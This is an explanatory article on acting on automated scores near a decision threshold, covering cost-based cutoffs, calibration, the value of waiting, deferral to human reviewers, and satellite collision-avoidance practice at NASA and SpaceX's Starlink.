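# Human oversight of automated outputs that stay near a decision threshold

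## Why outputs near a threshold are hard to act on

Many automated systems reduce a situation to a single score or probability, and people act when it reaches a fixed value, called the decision threshold or cutoff. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, air traffic controllers to spot aircraft on converging paths, and child-protection agencies to sort reports of neglect. When an output is far from the cutoff, people have little to decide. A borderline output is so close to the cutoff that ordinary error, or the next piece of data, could move it across.

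Suppose a monitoring system estimates the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, and the operator's rule is to act at exactly that figure. The operator can act now, wait for the next measurement, or take a reversible action, which is a step that someone can easily undo or correct later, such as preparing to act. Acting risks a false alarm (action when nothing was wrong), and holding back risks a miss (no action when something was). Waiting may also take the operator past the commitment point, the last moment at which a decision to act can still take effect in time.

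### Where the threshold comes from

The standard way to set a cutoff is to weigh the two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the harm is coming. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). The two are equal at

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

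and above that value acting is the cheaper choice. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Equal costs give a cutoff of 0.5, and the cutoff falls as misses become more expensive relative to false alarms.

Medicine uses the same rule in different notation. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the version that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in the 1970s. Their threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%.

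Both losses in the formula are differences between outcomes, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose that acting causes a loss of 1 whether or not the harm was coming, and that the harm, if nobody prevents it, causes a loss of 10,000. The loss from a false alarm is then 1, and the loss from a miss is 9,999, because the operator who missed avoided the loss of 1 from acting. The cutoff is exactly 1 in 10,000, the figure in the opening example.

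When the probability p is close to the cutoff p*, acting and doing nothing have nearly the same expected loss. The difference is (p − p*) × (C(false alarm) + C(miss)). If the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 and the operator does nothing at 1.2 in 10,000, the extra expected loss is a fifth of the loss from a false alarm. If the probability and the losses were exactly right and no more data were coming, borderline cases would matter least, and the operator could choose at random. They are hard in practice because these conditions rarely hold together.

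### Doubt about the probability and the costs

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning stated probabilities that agree with how often the event happens. Under the definition in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025), an 80% forecast from a calibrated model corresponds to an 80% chance of the event. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that calibration is enough to make the cost-based cutoff the best available for someone who sees only the output and nothing else about the case. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score that only ranks cases by risk is not enough, because the cost-based cutoff requires calibrated estimates.

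*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used with a single cutoff does not have to be calibrated everywhere. It is enough if cases scored above the cutoff have an actual risk above it and cases scored below it have an actual risk below it. If the disease may be more common in one hospital than in another, the model needs to be calibrated across a range of values. Either way, the model must be accurate around the cutoff, and a good average over all outputs is weak evidence that it is.

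Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which an event happens in 75% of cases and the cutoff is 0.75. A forecast of 0.75 for every case would be perfectly calibrated. If the model instead gives slightly less than 0.75 when the event is coming and slightly more when it is not, anyone who applies the cutoff gets every case wrong, however small the differences are. The example is artificial, because the model has to put the cases in exactly the wrong order, but it shows how much a tiny error can matter when outputs cluster around a cutoff. The researchers propose measuring calibration over whole ranges of outputs, including the range above any given cutoff, and prove that a small error on this measure limits how much a decision-maker could gain by shifting the cutoff.

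Checking calibration is harder still for rare events. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, an analyst would need about 100,000 outputs at that level to expect even ten events.

A good system can also look unreliable when the event it predicts is rare. People understandably judge a system by its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that turn out to be right. But if the cutoff is a probability of 1 in 10,000, a perfectly calibrated system's alerts exactly at the cutoff are right only once in 10,000 times. A low positive predictive value may simply result from keeping the miss rate low. In a less extreme case, *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* finds that officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places.

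The harms weighed in setting a threshold are no more certain than the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to their threshold formula for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against the consequences of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the threshold, so a 15% risk would justify treatment for a patient whose threshold is 10% but not for one whose threshold is 20%. The researchers suggest this weighting is one reason doctors' observed thresholds differ from the calculated ones.

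False alarms may also do harm beyond the response they trigger, because they can lead to alert fatigue, which worsens the response to later alerts. *Clinical decision support (CDS) alert fatigue*, a US government page from the eCQI Resource Center, defines it as occurring when a clinician who has received too many alerts begins to override or ignore further ones without attending to them. To override an alert is to decide against the automated recommendation. *Alert fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that clinicians override the vast majority of warnings from computerised ordering systems, including "critical" ones.

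A high override rate does not prove fatigue, since people may be right to override many of those warnings. The mechanism is also less settled than the word "fatigue" suggests. AHRQ summarises a 2017 cohort study in which primary care clinicians overrode more alerts when a patient had several at once, but overrides were unrelated to total workload or to repeated exposure to the same alert. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that many publications on the subject do not formally define it. If fatigue does weaken later responses, a false alarm does more harm than it appears to and the cutoff should be higher, but these findings don't show by how much.

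### What waiting is worth

Many scores change as new data arrives. The collision probability in a satellite warning, for example, changes with each new round of tracking data. The operator can then compare acting now with acting after the next update. The value of waiting is the expected benefit of deciding later.

Suppose again that the output is 1 in 10,000, acting costs 1 and the harm is 10,000. Suppose also that the next measurement will move the probability to either 0 or 2 in 10,000, with equal chance, and that acting late costs 1.5. (The two possible values must average to the present figure if the score is calibrated, because a predictable rise would mean the present figure was too low.) If the probability falls to 0, an operator who waited does nothing, at no cost. If it rises to 2 in 10,000, the expected harm from doing nothing is 2, so the operator acts at a cost of 1.5. Waiting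 therefore has an expected cost of 0.75, compared with 1 for acting now. The value of waiting is 0.25, even though acting and not acting are equal under the one-off formula.

The advantage shrinks as the penalty for acting late rises, and it disappears at a penalty of 2, because half of 2 is 1. Above 2, the operator would rather run the risk than act late.

How far the update can move the score also matters. If the next measurement could only bring the score to 0.9 or 1.1 in 10,000, and late action is justified only at 1.5, waiting would gain nothing. Doctors face the same problem when they order tests. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe an exercise test after which the probability of disease would be 0.98 if the result were abnormal and 0.76 if it were normal. Many physicians would not consider the test worth doing for diagnosis. A test is worth doing only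 if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which supports further testing only when the probability lies between a lower "testing" threshold and an upper "test-treatment" threshold.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that nothing bad happens in the meantime. If a tenth of the danger comes before the next measurement, the expected loss from waiting rises by 0.1 to 0.85. If a quarter does, the expected loss is 1 and waiting no longer has an advantage.

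Late action may also turn out to be impossible, because the crew is busy or the commitment point has passed. At the cutoff, this does limited damage, because even doing nothing has an expected loss of only 1. If late action is available only half the time, waiting has an expected loss of 0.875. An operator who waits on an output above the cutoff relies heavily on being able to act later. For an output of 1.5 in 10,000 that will move to 0 or to 3, the expected loss from waiting is 0.75 if late action is guaranteed. It rises to 1, the same as acting now, if there is a one-in-three chance that late action will be unavailable, and to 1.5 if it is certain to be unavailable.

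Hurricane researchers have built this reasoning into a decision model. The usual rule for storm preparation is to protect a site when C < pL, where C is the cost of protecting it, p is the chance of a strike and L is the loss if the storm hits it unprotected. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) argues that treating this as a one-time choice neglects the value of waiting for updated forecasts. A related paper by Regnier and Harr, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replaces "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait". The operator chooses again every six hours, when a new forecast arrives, and preparation gets more expensive as the storm approaches. Under the new rule, the operator prepares only if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting. In the running example, C is 1, pL is 1 and the value of waiting is 0.25,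 so the operator waits because C is greater than 0.75.

### Irreversible choices and steps that can be undone

The general argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner can either preserve or permanently develop, when the future benefits are uncertain. An owner who develops now loses the chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that choice open quasi-option value, which later writers often shortened to option value.

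The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner deciding whether to keep or clear a forest. Clearing it in the second period yields 140 in total. Keeping it yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be less valuable. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise.

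*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model to make its conditions clear. Option value is the expected value of choosing once the facts are known, minus the expected value of the choice that looks better today. It is never negative and does not require the decision-maker to be risk-averse. But Fisher writes that postponing the decision would gain nothing if waiting brought no information.

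Irreversibility can favour acting early as well as delaying. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, governments cannot recover money spent on controlling emissions, but they also cannot reverse the warming that builds up while they wait. Warning systems have the same problem, because the operator cannot recover the resources used on a needless action and cannot undo an accident. Option value is a reason to avoid whichever choice rules out more later options, and near the commitment point that choice may well be doing nothing.

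This is why a reversible action can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the operator can prepare at a loss of 0.1, which keeps the loss from late action at 1 instead of 1.5. The expected loss is then 0.1 plus half of 1, or 0.6, against 0.75 for waiting without preparing and 1 for acting at once. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car at 120 km/h whose camera picks up a dark shape 300 metres ahead. The car brakes, though the chance that the shape is an obstacle is only 0.008. Braking at such a low probability makes sense because the car can release the brake, which it does when the radar comes into range within 100 metres and finds nothing.

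Achenchabe and colleagues penalize the decision-maker for errors, delay and each change of decision. On a large set of benchmark data, systems that could revoke a decision did significantly better than systems that could not, and those that accounted for the penalty for changing generally did better still. Useful reversals were rare, so doing well depended largely on not reversing without good reason.

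If an alert starts whenever the score rises above one value and ends whenever it falls below the same value, a score that hovers near that value will repeatedly switch the alert on and off. The engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to start the alert and a lower one to end it. Thermostats use the same method to avoid switching the heating at every fraction of a degree. An alert that starts at 1.2 in 10,000 and ends at 0.8 will not switch on or off while the score moves between 0.9 and 1.1.

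An operator can use the loss from each switch to decide how far apart to set the thresholds for starting and stopping. If each switch adds a loss of 0.2 and the operator looks only one step ahead, starting to act is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce losses by more than 0.2. In the running example, that means starting at 1.2 in 10,000 and stopping at 0.8 in 10,000. The drawback is that the same score can now lead to different behaviour depending on earlier scores. At 1 in 10,000, the alert is on if the score has fallen from above 1.2 and off if it has risen from below 0.8.

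### Scores that the system issues only once

Some scores, such as those for screening scans, are calculated once and never updated. Waiting then doesn't help, and any new information has to come from another source, usually a person.

The theory of handing cases over goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 published an optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to decide. Researchers call this option to decline the "reject option". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for the simplest case, where either error has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of c, which is less than 0.5. The system should decide "no" when the probability that "yes" is correct is below c, and "yes" when it is above 1 − c. In between, either answer has an expected penalty of at least c, so handing the case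 over is no worse than guessing. If c is 0.2, the system declines every case with a probability from 0.2 to 0.8. This range around the threshold, in which the system leaves the decision to a person, is called a deferral band.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses the same two-threshold design with a fixed budget for human review. When both errors are equally bad, the value of a review is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This peaks at 0.5, so the reviewers should get the cases closest to 0.5. The same calculation applies when one error is worse than the other. The value of a perfect check then peaks at p*, where the operator's own choice matters least.

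When costs are unequal, the band can be very lopsided. In the running example, a perfect check that cost 0.1 would be worthwhile at probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 90%, because even at high probabilities it would spare the operator some needless actions. If the reviewer wrongly cleared one real danger in a thousand, the upper end would fall from 90% to about 8%, since each of those errors costs nearly 10,000. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers and perfectly calibrated scores, which real systems don't have.

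Chow's rule also assumes that the probability estimates are accurate and that the penalty for a referral is fixed. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the penalty as varying with the state of the system, because experts have limited capacity. A case worth referring when the queue is short may therefore not be worth referring when it is long.

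*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for declining a case. The case may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity can remain however much training data is added, for instance when the inputs lack the feature that would tell the two classes apart. A deferral band helps with ambiguous cases. It protects much less against unfamiliar ones, because a model can give an unfamiliar input a score far from the cutoff and still be wrong.

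Reviewers may also follow the score without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic. A randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, also found that systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy, by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

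*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides clinicians' mistakes with automated advice into commission errors, where they follow wrong advice despite having contrary information, and omission errors, where they fail to act because no prompt came. Outputs near a threshold can lead to both. A score just above the cutoff triggers an alert that a busy person may follow without question, while a score just below it, with almost the same risk, may trigger no alert.

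## Satellite collision warnings: manoeuvre now or wait for better tracking

Satellite operators often learn of a possible collision days ahead, and the estimated risk changes with each new round of tracking until the two objects have passed each other. The main defence is a small engine burn that shifts the satellite's path. A burn uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and can bring the satellite closer to another object. In most cases the estimated risk falls before the closest approach, so an operator who waits can usually skip the burn, but one who waits too long may not have time to make it.

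### From a warning to a decision

The August 2026 revision of NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* describes how the US military screens for conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit (NASA, 2026). The operator of a satellite in low orbit sends the military a prediction of the satellite's path over the next seven days, including any planned manoeuvres. At least once a day, Space Force staff move an imaginary ellipsoid along that path and list every catalogued satellite or piece of debris that would enter it.

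For each object on the list, the operator receives a conjunction data message. It contains the time of closest approach, the expected positions and velocities of the two objects at that time, and the uncertainty in each. The ellipsoid that represents the position uncertainty is often much larger than the region in which a collision could happen, so many of these messages concern harmless passes. Space Force staff leave it to the operator to work out which passes are dangerous or hire someone to do it. NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) team does this for the agency's uncrewed missions.

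The usual measure of danger is the probability of collision, or Pc. NASA's *Step 2*, a web page on risk assessment, defines it as the likelihood that the actual distance between two satellites will be smaller than their combined size. CARA pays attention to an event when Pc is above 1 in 10 million and requires action when it is above 1 in 10,000. In the thousandfold range between those values, the team watches but does not have to act.

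Most of the industry also uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Under the formula in the previous section, that figure suits an operator for whom a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. NASA instead bases the choice on the operator's tolerance for risk and the number of conjunctions the operator can handle, and it defends 1 in 10,000 mainly on the threshold's record of balancing safety against disruption. A cautious operator can choose 1 in 100,000. An operator with too many warnings to handle can use 1 in 1,000 for collisions that would produce little debris, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces.

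Even when the probability of collision (Pc) is above the threshold, NASA wants the operator to check that the tracking data are fit to act on before a burn, because a burn based on bad data can make a collision more likely. Analysts estimate an orbit from observations collected over some period and then project it forward to the closest approach. If the projection is longer than the period of observation, NASA usually treats the object as too poorly tracked to justify a manoeuvre. Some messages have no uncertainty estimate for one of the objects, so analysts cannot calculate a Pc. Space Force staff can try to get more observations by raising the object's priority or assigning more sensors to it, but those sensors are also needed for other work, and bad weather or a broken instrument may rule out an observation.

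NASA advises operators to manoeuvre if the probability of collision (Pc) is above the threshold at the commitment point, the last moment when a burn can still be in place before the closest approach. An operator who sees a Pc of 3 in 10,000 four days ahead would therefore prepare a burn, and carry it out if Pc is still that high at the commitment point. Because the operator applies the rule only once, Pc can cross the threshold several times during the week without causing repeated starts and stops.

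The commitment point depends on how quickly everyone involved can work. In one of NASA's examples, an operator submits a prediction at noon that starts from the satellite's position at midnight, so the data are 12 hours old when submitted. If screening takes eight hours and analysis two more, the data are 22 hours old before anyone can use them. The military's routine screening runs every eight hours, and results for a file that just misses one cycle can take up to 16 hours. The operator should also have the planned burn screened, so they may have to decide most of a day before the closest approach, before better tracking data arrive.

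### Why the probability can rise and then fall

A simplified formula shows how Pc behaves as tracking improves. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects, d the expected distance between them at closest approach, and σ the uncertainty in that distance. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects,

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

This is the area in which the objects would touch, πR², multiplied by the probability density at the point of impact. When σ is large, the possible positions are spread over a wide area, so the chance of hitting any small target is low. As σ shrinks, the possible positions cluster around the expected distance, which raises Pc while a collision is still compatible with the data and lowers it once the data begin to rule a collision out.

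The table uses a combined radius of 10 m. It compares an event in which the expected distance stays at 600 m with one in which the objects are heading straight for each other. NASA's threshold is 10 in 100,000.

| Uncertainty σ | Pc if the expected distance is 600 m | Pc if the expected distance is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4.2 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 424 m | 10.2 in 100,000 | 28 in 100,000 |
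| 200 m | 1.4 in 100,000 | 125 in 100,000 |
| 100 m | practically zero | 500 in 100,000 |

In the 600 m case, Pc more than doubles, just crosses the threshold and then falls sharply, although the expected distance stays the same. Pc peaks at about 0.37 × R²/d² when σ equals d divided by the square root of 2, which here is 424 m. For objects of this size, Pc can never reach 1 in 10,000 if the expected distance is more than about 607 m, however uncertain the tracking is.

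In practice the expected distance moves too, because new observations correct the old estimate. Suppose an event is at its peak, with d at 600 m and σ at 424 m, and the next round of tracking will reduce σ to 200 m. If the stated uncertainty is accurate, Pc then has a 79% chance of falling below the threshold. In the other 21% of cases it stays above, averaging about 4.5 in 10,000. The average over all cases is still 1 in 10,000, as it must be for a calibrated probability, but those 21% now contain about 92% of the collision risk.

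This is why Pc falls after most warnings, even when the system is working well. A drop after a day of waiting gives the operator no reason to think that the first figure was wrong. In this calculation, waiting for better tracking avoids about four burns in five and leaves about 8% of the risk, provided that a burn is still possible after the update.

### How poor tracking can hide a collision course

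The main objection to Pc is that an operator could make a satellite look safer by tracking it less well, an effect engineers call probability dilution. In the top row of the table, where σ is 1,000 m, two objects on course for a direct hit have a Pc of 5 in 100,000, almost the same as for objects expected to pass 600 m apart. Both figures are below NASA's threshold. Once σ is above about 707 m, no expected distance is small enough to bring Pc up to 1 in 10,000.

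NASA lists 2019 work by Balch and colleagues among the more conservative alternatives to Pc. They argued that dilution is a basic fault in using Pc as a measure of safety. With poor enough data, the calculation assigns a probability of more than 99.99% to a safe pass whether or not the objects are about to collide, so in their view that result cannot be evidence of safety.

Defenders of Pc reply that the low figure correctly describes what the operator knows. If 100,000 pairs of objects passed each other under the conditions in the top row, with an expected distance of 600 m, about four pairs would collide. An operator who manoeuvred every time would make about 24,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided. If operators had to prove a satellite was safe before leaving it alone, they would have to move it for many of the poorly tracked objects that come near it. NASA accepts that other methods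 are more cautious and encourages operators to use them if they want to, but it still recommends Pc, partly because Pc is the industry standard.

The reply is right about average risk, but it assumes that tracking will improve in time. If the objects are on a collision course, more data will raise Pc, as in the right-hand column of the table, and the operator can then act. If no more data arrive before the commitment point, Pc stays low and the satellite stays on course. NASA's data test can show that such a Pc is unreliable, but NASA then advises against manoeuvring on that data, so the danger remains. NASA also recommends acting whenever the expected distance is smaller than the combined radius of the objects, whatever the Pc. That rule would catch the direct hit in the top row, but not an expected distance of 50 m, which is almost as dangerous at that σ.

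Understated uncertainty can also hide a risk. SpaceX (2026), which runs the Starlink internet satellites, complained in its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses them, that some operators publish predictions that greatly understate their uncertainty. It said others publish physically implausible paths. In the example above, if the real σ is 424 m but the operator's file gives 200 m, the calculated Pc is 1.4 in 100,000 instead of 10.2 in 100,000. For active satellites, a calibrated Pc therefore depends on other companies stating their uncertainty accurately.

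### Burning early or burning late

A small change of speed moves a satellite further the earlier it is made. On a nearly circular orbit, a satellite that changes its speed along its path by v drifts roughly 3 × v × t from where it would have been after a time t. Moving it by 1 km takes about 4 mm per second if the burn comes a day ahead, and about 31 mm per second if it comes three hours ahead. According to NASA, an early manoeuvre can be smaller, but most events drop to a low risk before the closest approach, so operators who wait are more likely to find that no manoeuvre is necessary.

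NASA writes that there is "no clear rubric" for choosing between manoeuvring now and waiting for better tracking. It adds that practical matters often determine the choice, such as whether staff will be available for a late burn and how much disruption a large burn would cause.

The running example shows why a general rule is hard to find. At the event's peak, the expected distance is 600 m and σ is 424 m. To bring Pc down to NASA's manoeuvre target of about 3 in a million, an operator who burns a day ahead has to move the satellite by about 670 m, which takes a burn of 2.6 mm per second. An operator who waits until three hours before the pass will need a burn in only 21% of cases. If the expected distance is then 300 m and σ is 200 m, the better tracking means the satellite has to move by only about 390 m, but the burn takes 12 mm per second. Multiplied by 21%, that averages about 2.5 mm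 per second, so the two policies use practically the same amount of fuel.

An operator should wait if every burn, however small, takes up valuable observing time, because waiting means far fewer burns. It should manoeuvre early if it might be unable to burn at the last moment. The value-of-waiting calculation in the previous section depends on the same two factors.

Operators can prepare a manoeuvre while they wait for better tracking. Several teams at the European Space Agency (ESA) typically start preparing one when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Oktenli's essay *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (The Space Review, 2026). Preparing takes staff time, but the teams do not have to carry out the manoeuvre, and they can decide later because the plan is ready when the last data arrive.

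In 2019 ESA tested how much early warnings reveal about the final collision risk by running a public machine-learning competition, the Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge. It used conjunction data messages from real events between 2015 and 2019. Entrants had to predict each event's final risk from messages issued at least two days before the closest approach, and the scoring penalised missed high-risk events more heavily than false alarms. A very simple method that used the latest available risk as its forecast did better than most entries. The history of an event therefore added little to its most recent message, and an operator who sees Pc fall over three messages has little reason to assume that it will keep falling.

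Once an operator decides to manoeuvre, NASA recommends lowering the collision probability to at least 1.5 orders of magnitude below the threshold, a factor of about 32. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the target is about 3.2 in a million or lower. The figure comes from a 2019 study by Hall, who found that larger reductions brought diminishing returns in lowering a satellite's lifetime risk.

The new path also needs checking, because moving away from one object can bring the satellite close to another. The operator should submit a prediction that includes the burn, have it screened against the full catalogue, and make sure no other conjunction has a Pc above the threshold. Some operators check a planned burn only against the list of nearby objects they already have. This works well for debris but not for a satellite whose operator is also planning a move, and two such manoeuvres can put the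 satellites on a worse course than if neither had moved. NASA therefore wants the operators to contact each other, agree on which satellite will move, and keep the other one on its published path until the pass is over.

### Starlink's automatic manoeuvres

SpaceX has replaced most of this deliberation with a rule. Its satellites manoeuvre automatically when Pc is above 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX also uses criteria based on the expected distance. The Pc threshold is about 333 times lower than NASA's and near the bottom of the range in which CARA would only watch. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the older Starlink satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and the newer ones 142,015, a total of 207,152, or more than 1,100 a day.

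Under the cost formula, a threshold of 3 in 10 million suits an operator for whom a collision is about 3.3 million times as bad as a needless burn. That ratio may well be reasonable for SpaceX, because an automated burn takes little staff time and the debris from a collision would threaten thousands of the company's other satellites at similar altitudes.

A low threshold also protects against probability dilution. With a combined radius of 10 m, the calculated risk of a direct hit can fall below NASA's threshold once σ is above 0.7 km, but below SpaceX's only when σ is above about 13 km. However, a low threshold produces a huge number of false alarms. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented about 0.06 collisions on average. Events well above the cutoff would raise that figure, but nearly all the satellites would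 still have passed safely without moving.

Critics of the system focus on both the false alarms and the remaining risk. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Pultarova (2026) quotes Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety. Sgobba argues that changes in air drag make collision probabilities very inaccurate, and that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" and burning fuel, which shortens their working lives. Sgobba adds that doubling the number of satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet.

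Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million, and that SpaceX could reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. At that rate, a million manoeuvres would produce one collision on average, and a 63% chance of at least one. But Starlink satellites now start to manoeuvre at a probability below one in a million, so Lewis's figure cannot be a good estimate for most current manoeuvres. If each manoeuvre lowered the collision probability from 3 in 10 million by the 1.5 orders of magnitude that NASA recommends, a million of them would leave about a 1% chance of a collision. Lewis is right that small risks add up across a fleet, but the risk left after each manoeuvre is probably much lower than his figure.

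The number of manoeuvres is also a poor measure of how dangerous orbit has become. Starlink's total for the previous half-year was 148,696, and the fleet has been growing. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (2025), de Selding noted that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold, which makes the rise hard to interpret. A few objects cause a noticeable share of the manoeuvres. By SpaceX's count, its satellites manoeuvred 1,809 times in six months to avoid a single Chinese satellite, and the ten objects that caused the most manoeuvres accounted for 13,541.

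SpaceX usually moves its own satellites rather than asking the other operator to move theirs. But when another company's satellite is passing through the altitudes where Starlink operates, that company is responsible for avoiding a collision while the closest approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over as it gets near. If the other operator's early burn fails or does too little, the Starlink satellite can still move. This works because the decision to move an automated satellite can be made later than for one whose operator needs a day to plan.

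### When the warning comes too late

No threshold helps if the other satellite manoeuvres after a calculation that assumed it would stay on its path. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, a 2026 description of the company's own tracking system, gives an example from late 2025. A Starlink satellite and another company's satellite were due to pass about 9 km apart, and the estimated risk was zero. About five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 m. Within an hour of SpaceX's sensors detecting the change, the Starlink satellite had planned a burn to avoid a collision. Tesla Mag, a French news site, summarises a later SpaceX note that dates the event to 1 October 2025 and gives the final distance as 1 km.

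A second case, in August 2026, left less time. The updated warning reached the satellite STARLINK-2140 only 30 minutes before the closest approach, too late to fire its engine. The satellite instead turned its body and solar panels edge-on to the approaching object, and the two passed 134 m apart. Clubic's *Starlink frôle la collision* (2026) and Digi24's *SpaceX critică operatorii care lansează sateliți, dar nu le dezvăluie traiectoria* also report the event, but all three outlets rely on the account of SpaceX, which is campaigning for other operators to share their plans.

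NASA describes turning a satellite edge-on as generally much less effective than a burn. In the formula, Pc is proportional to R², and so to the area that the objects present to each other. Reducing that area by 90% would reduce Pc by a factor of ten, well short of the factor of 32 that NASA wants from a manoeuvre. But the satellite could still turn edge-on after the commitment point for a burn had passed, and could turn back afterwards.

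Late changes are common. SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). In 2026 Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites, and only about half of those satellites' operators shared their planned paths. Tesla Mag notes that not all of the 164,000 approaches were dangerous, but SpaceX says that if one of those manoeuvres had created a danger, its satellites would have lacked the information to avoid it.

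Waiting for better tracking helps when the other object is debris, because debris does not manoeuvre and each observation narrows down where it will be. When the other object is an active satellite whose operator publishes nothing, a manoeuvre in the last few hours can make a pass dangerous even if it looked safe after days of tracking. Knowing that operator's plans would help much more than an extra day of observation, which cannot reveal a manoeuvre the operator has not yet made.

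### What a satellite may do without asking

SpaceX uses the October 2025 case to argue for automation, writing that the satellite might not have avoided the danger if the response had needed human approval. A person checking every Starlink manoeuvre would see about 47 an hour, and if the risks were all near the cutoff, about one in 3 million would be a real collision course. That person would be unlikely to examine them carefully for long.

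Oktenli agrees that people should not approve every small correction, but objects to basing every other decision on the threshold alone. The probability of collision (Pc) depends on assumptions about the tracking, the size of the objects and the geometry of the encounter. Two events with the same Pc can call for different responses if one involves old data, a spacecraft with a crew, or a satellite that is nearly out of fuel. When software calculates Pc, compares it with a cutoff and then fires the engine, whoever set the cutoff has already made the decision, perhaps years earlier. Oktenli objects that this person may have thought of the cutoff as a measure of risk, not as permission to move.

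Oktenli proposes separating three questions: where the objects are likely to be, which response is best, and what the machine may do without human approval. People could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, within fixed limits. Larger manoeuvres, or ones near protected regions, would need stronger evidence, coordination with other operators or a new decision by a person. The machine would be allowed to do less on its own when the data are old, models give conflicting results or communication with the other operator fails. Each warning would also include the age of its data and the assumptions behind it, so that the recipient can tell a firm estimate from a weak one.

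The argument that a high collision probability (Pc) does not by itself authorise a manoeuvre is sound, and NASA's process already reflects it by testing the data and screening the planned burn before a satellite moves. It is a weaker criticism of SpaceX, because a company that deliberately chooses 3 in 10 million as the point at which its satellites will move has authorised those manoeuvres in advance. SpaceX should be judged on whether it has considered the cases in which the rule gives a bad answer, and whether someone can stop a manoeuvre when it does.

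An engine burn is also not fully reversible. The satellite can return to its old path, but it cannot recover the fuel, and other operators may already have changed their own plans in response. Oktenli describes how one fleet's manoeuvre can make another fleet's forecasts wrong and prompt a second manoeuvre, which creates new conjunctions. A correction that is small for one satellite may matter more when a fleet makes 1,100 of them a day.

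NASA recommends that the ground team for an automated fleet be able to pause or abort any planned manoeuvre, and to suspend automatic avoidance temporarily so that another operator can move. Unless the ground team intervenes or safety requires a change, the satellite should fly each burn as announced, even if a more efficient option appears later, so that other operators can rely on the published path. NASA cannot impose these practices on commercial operators.

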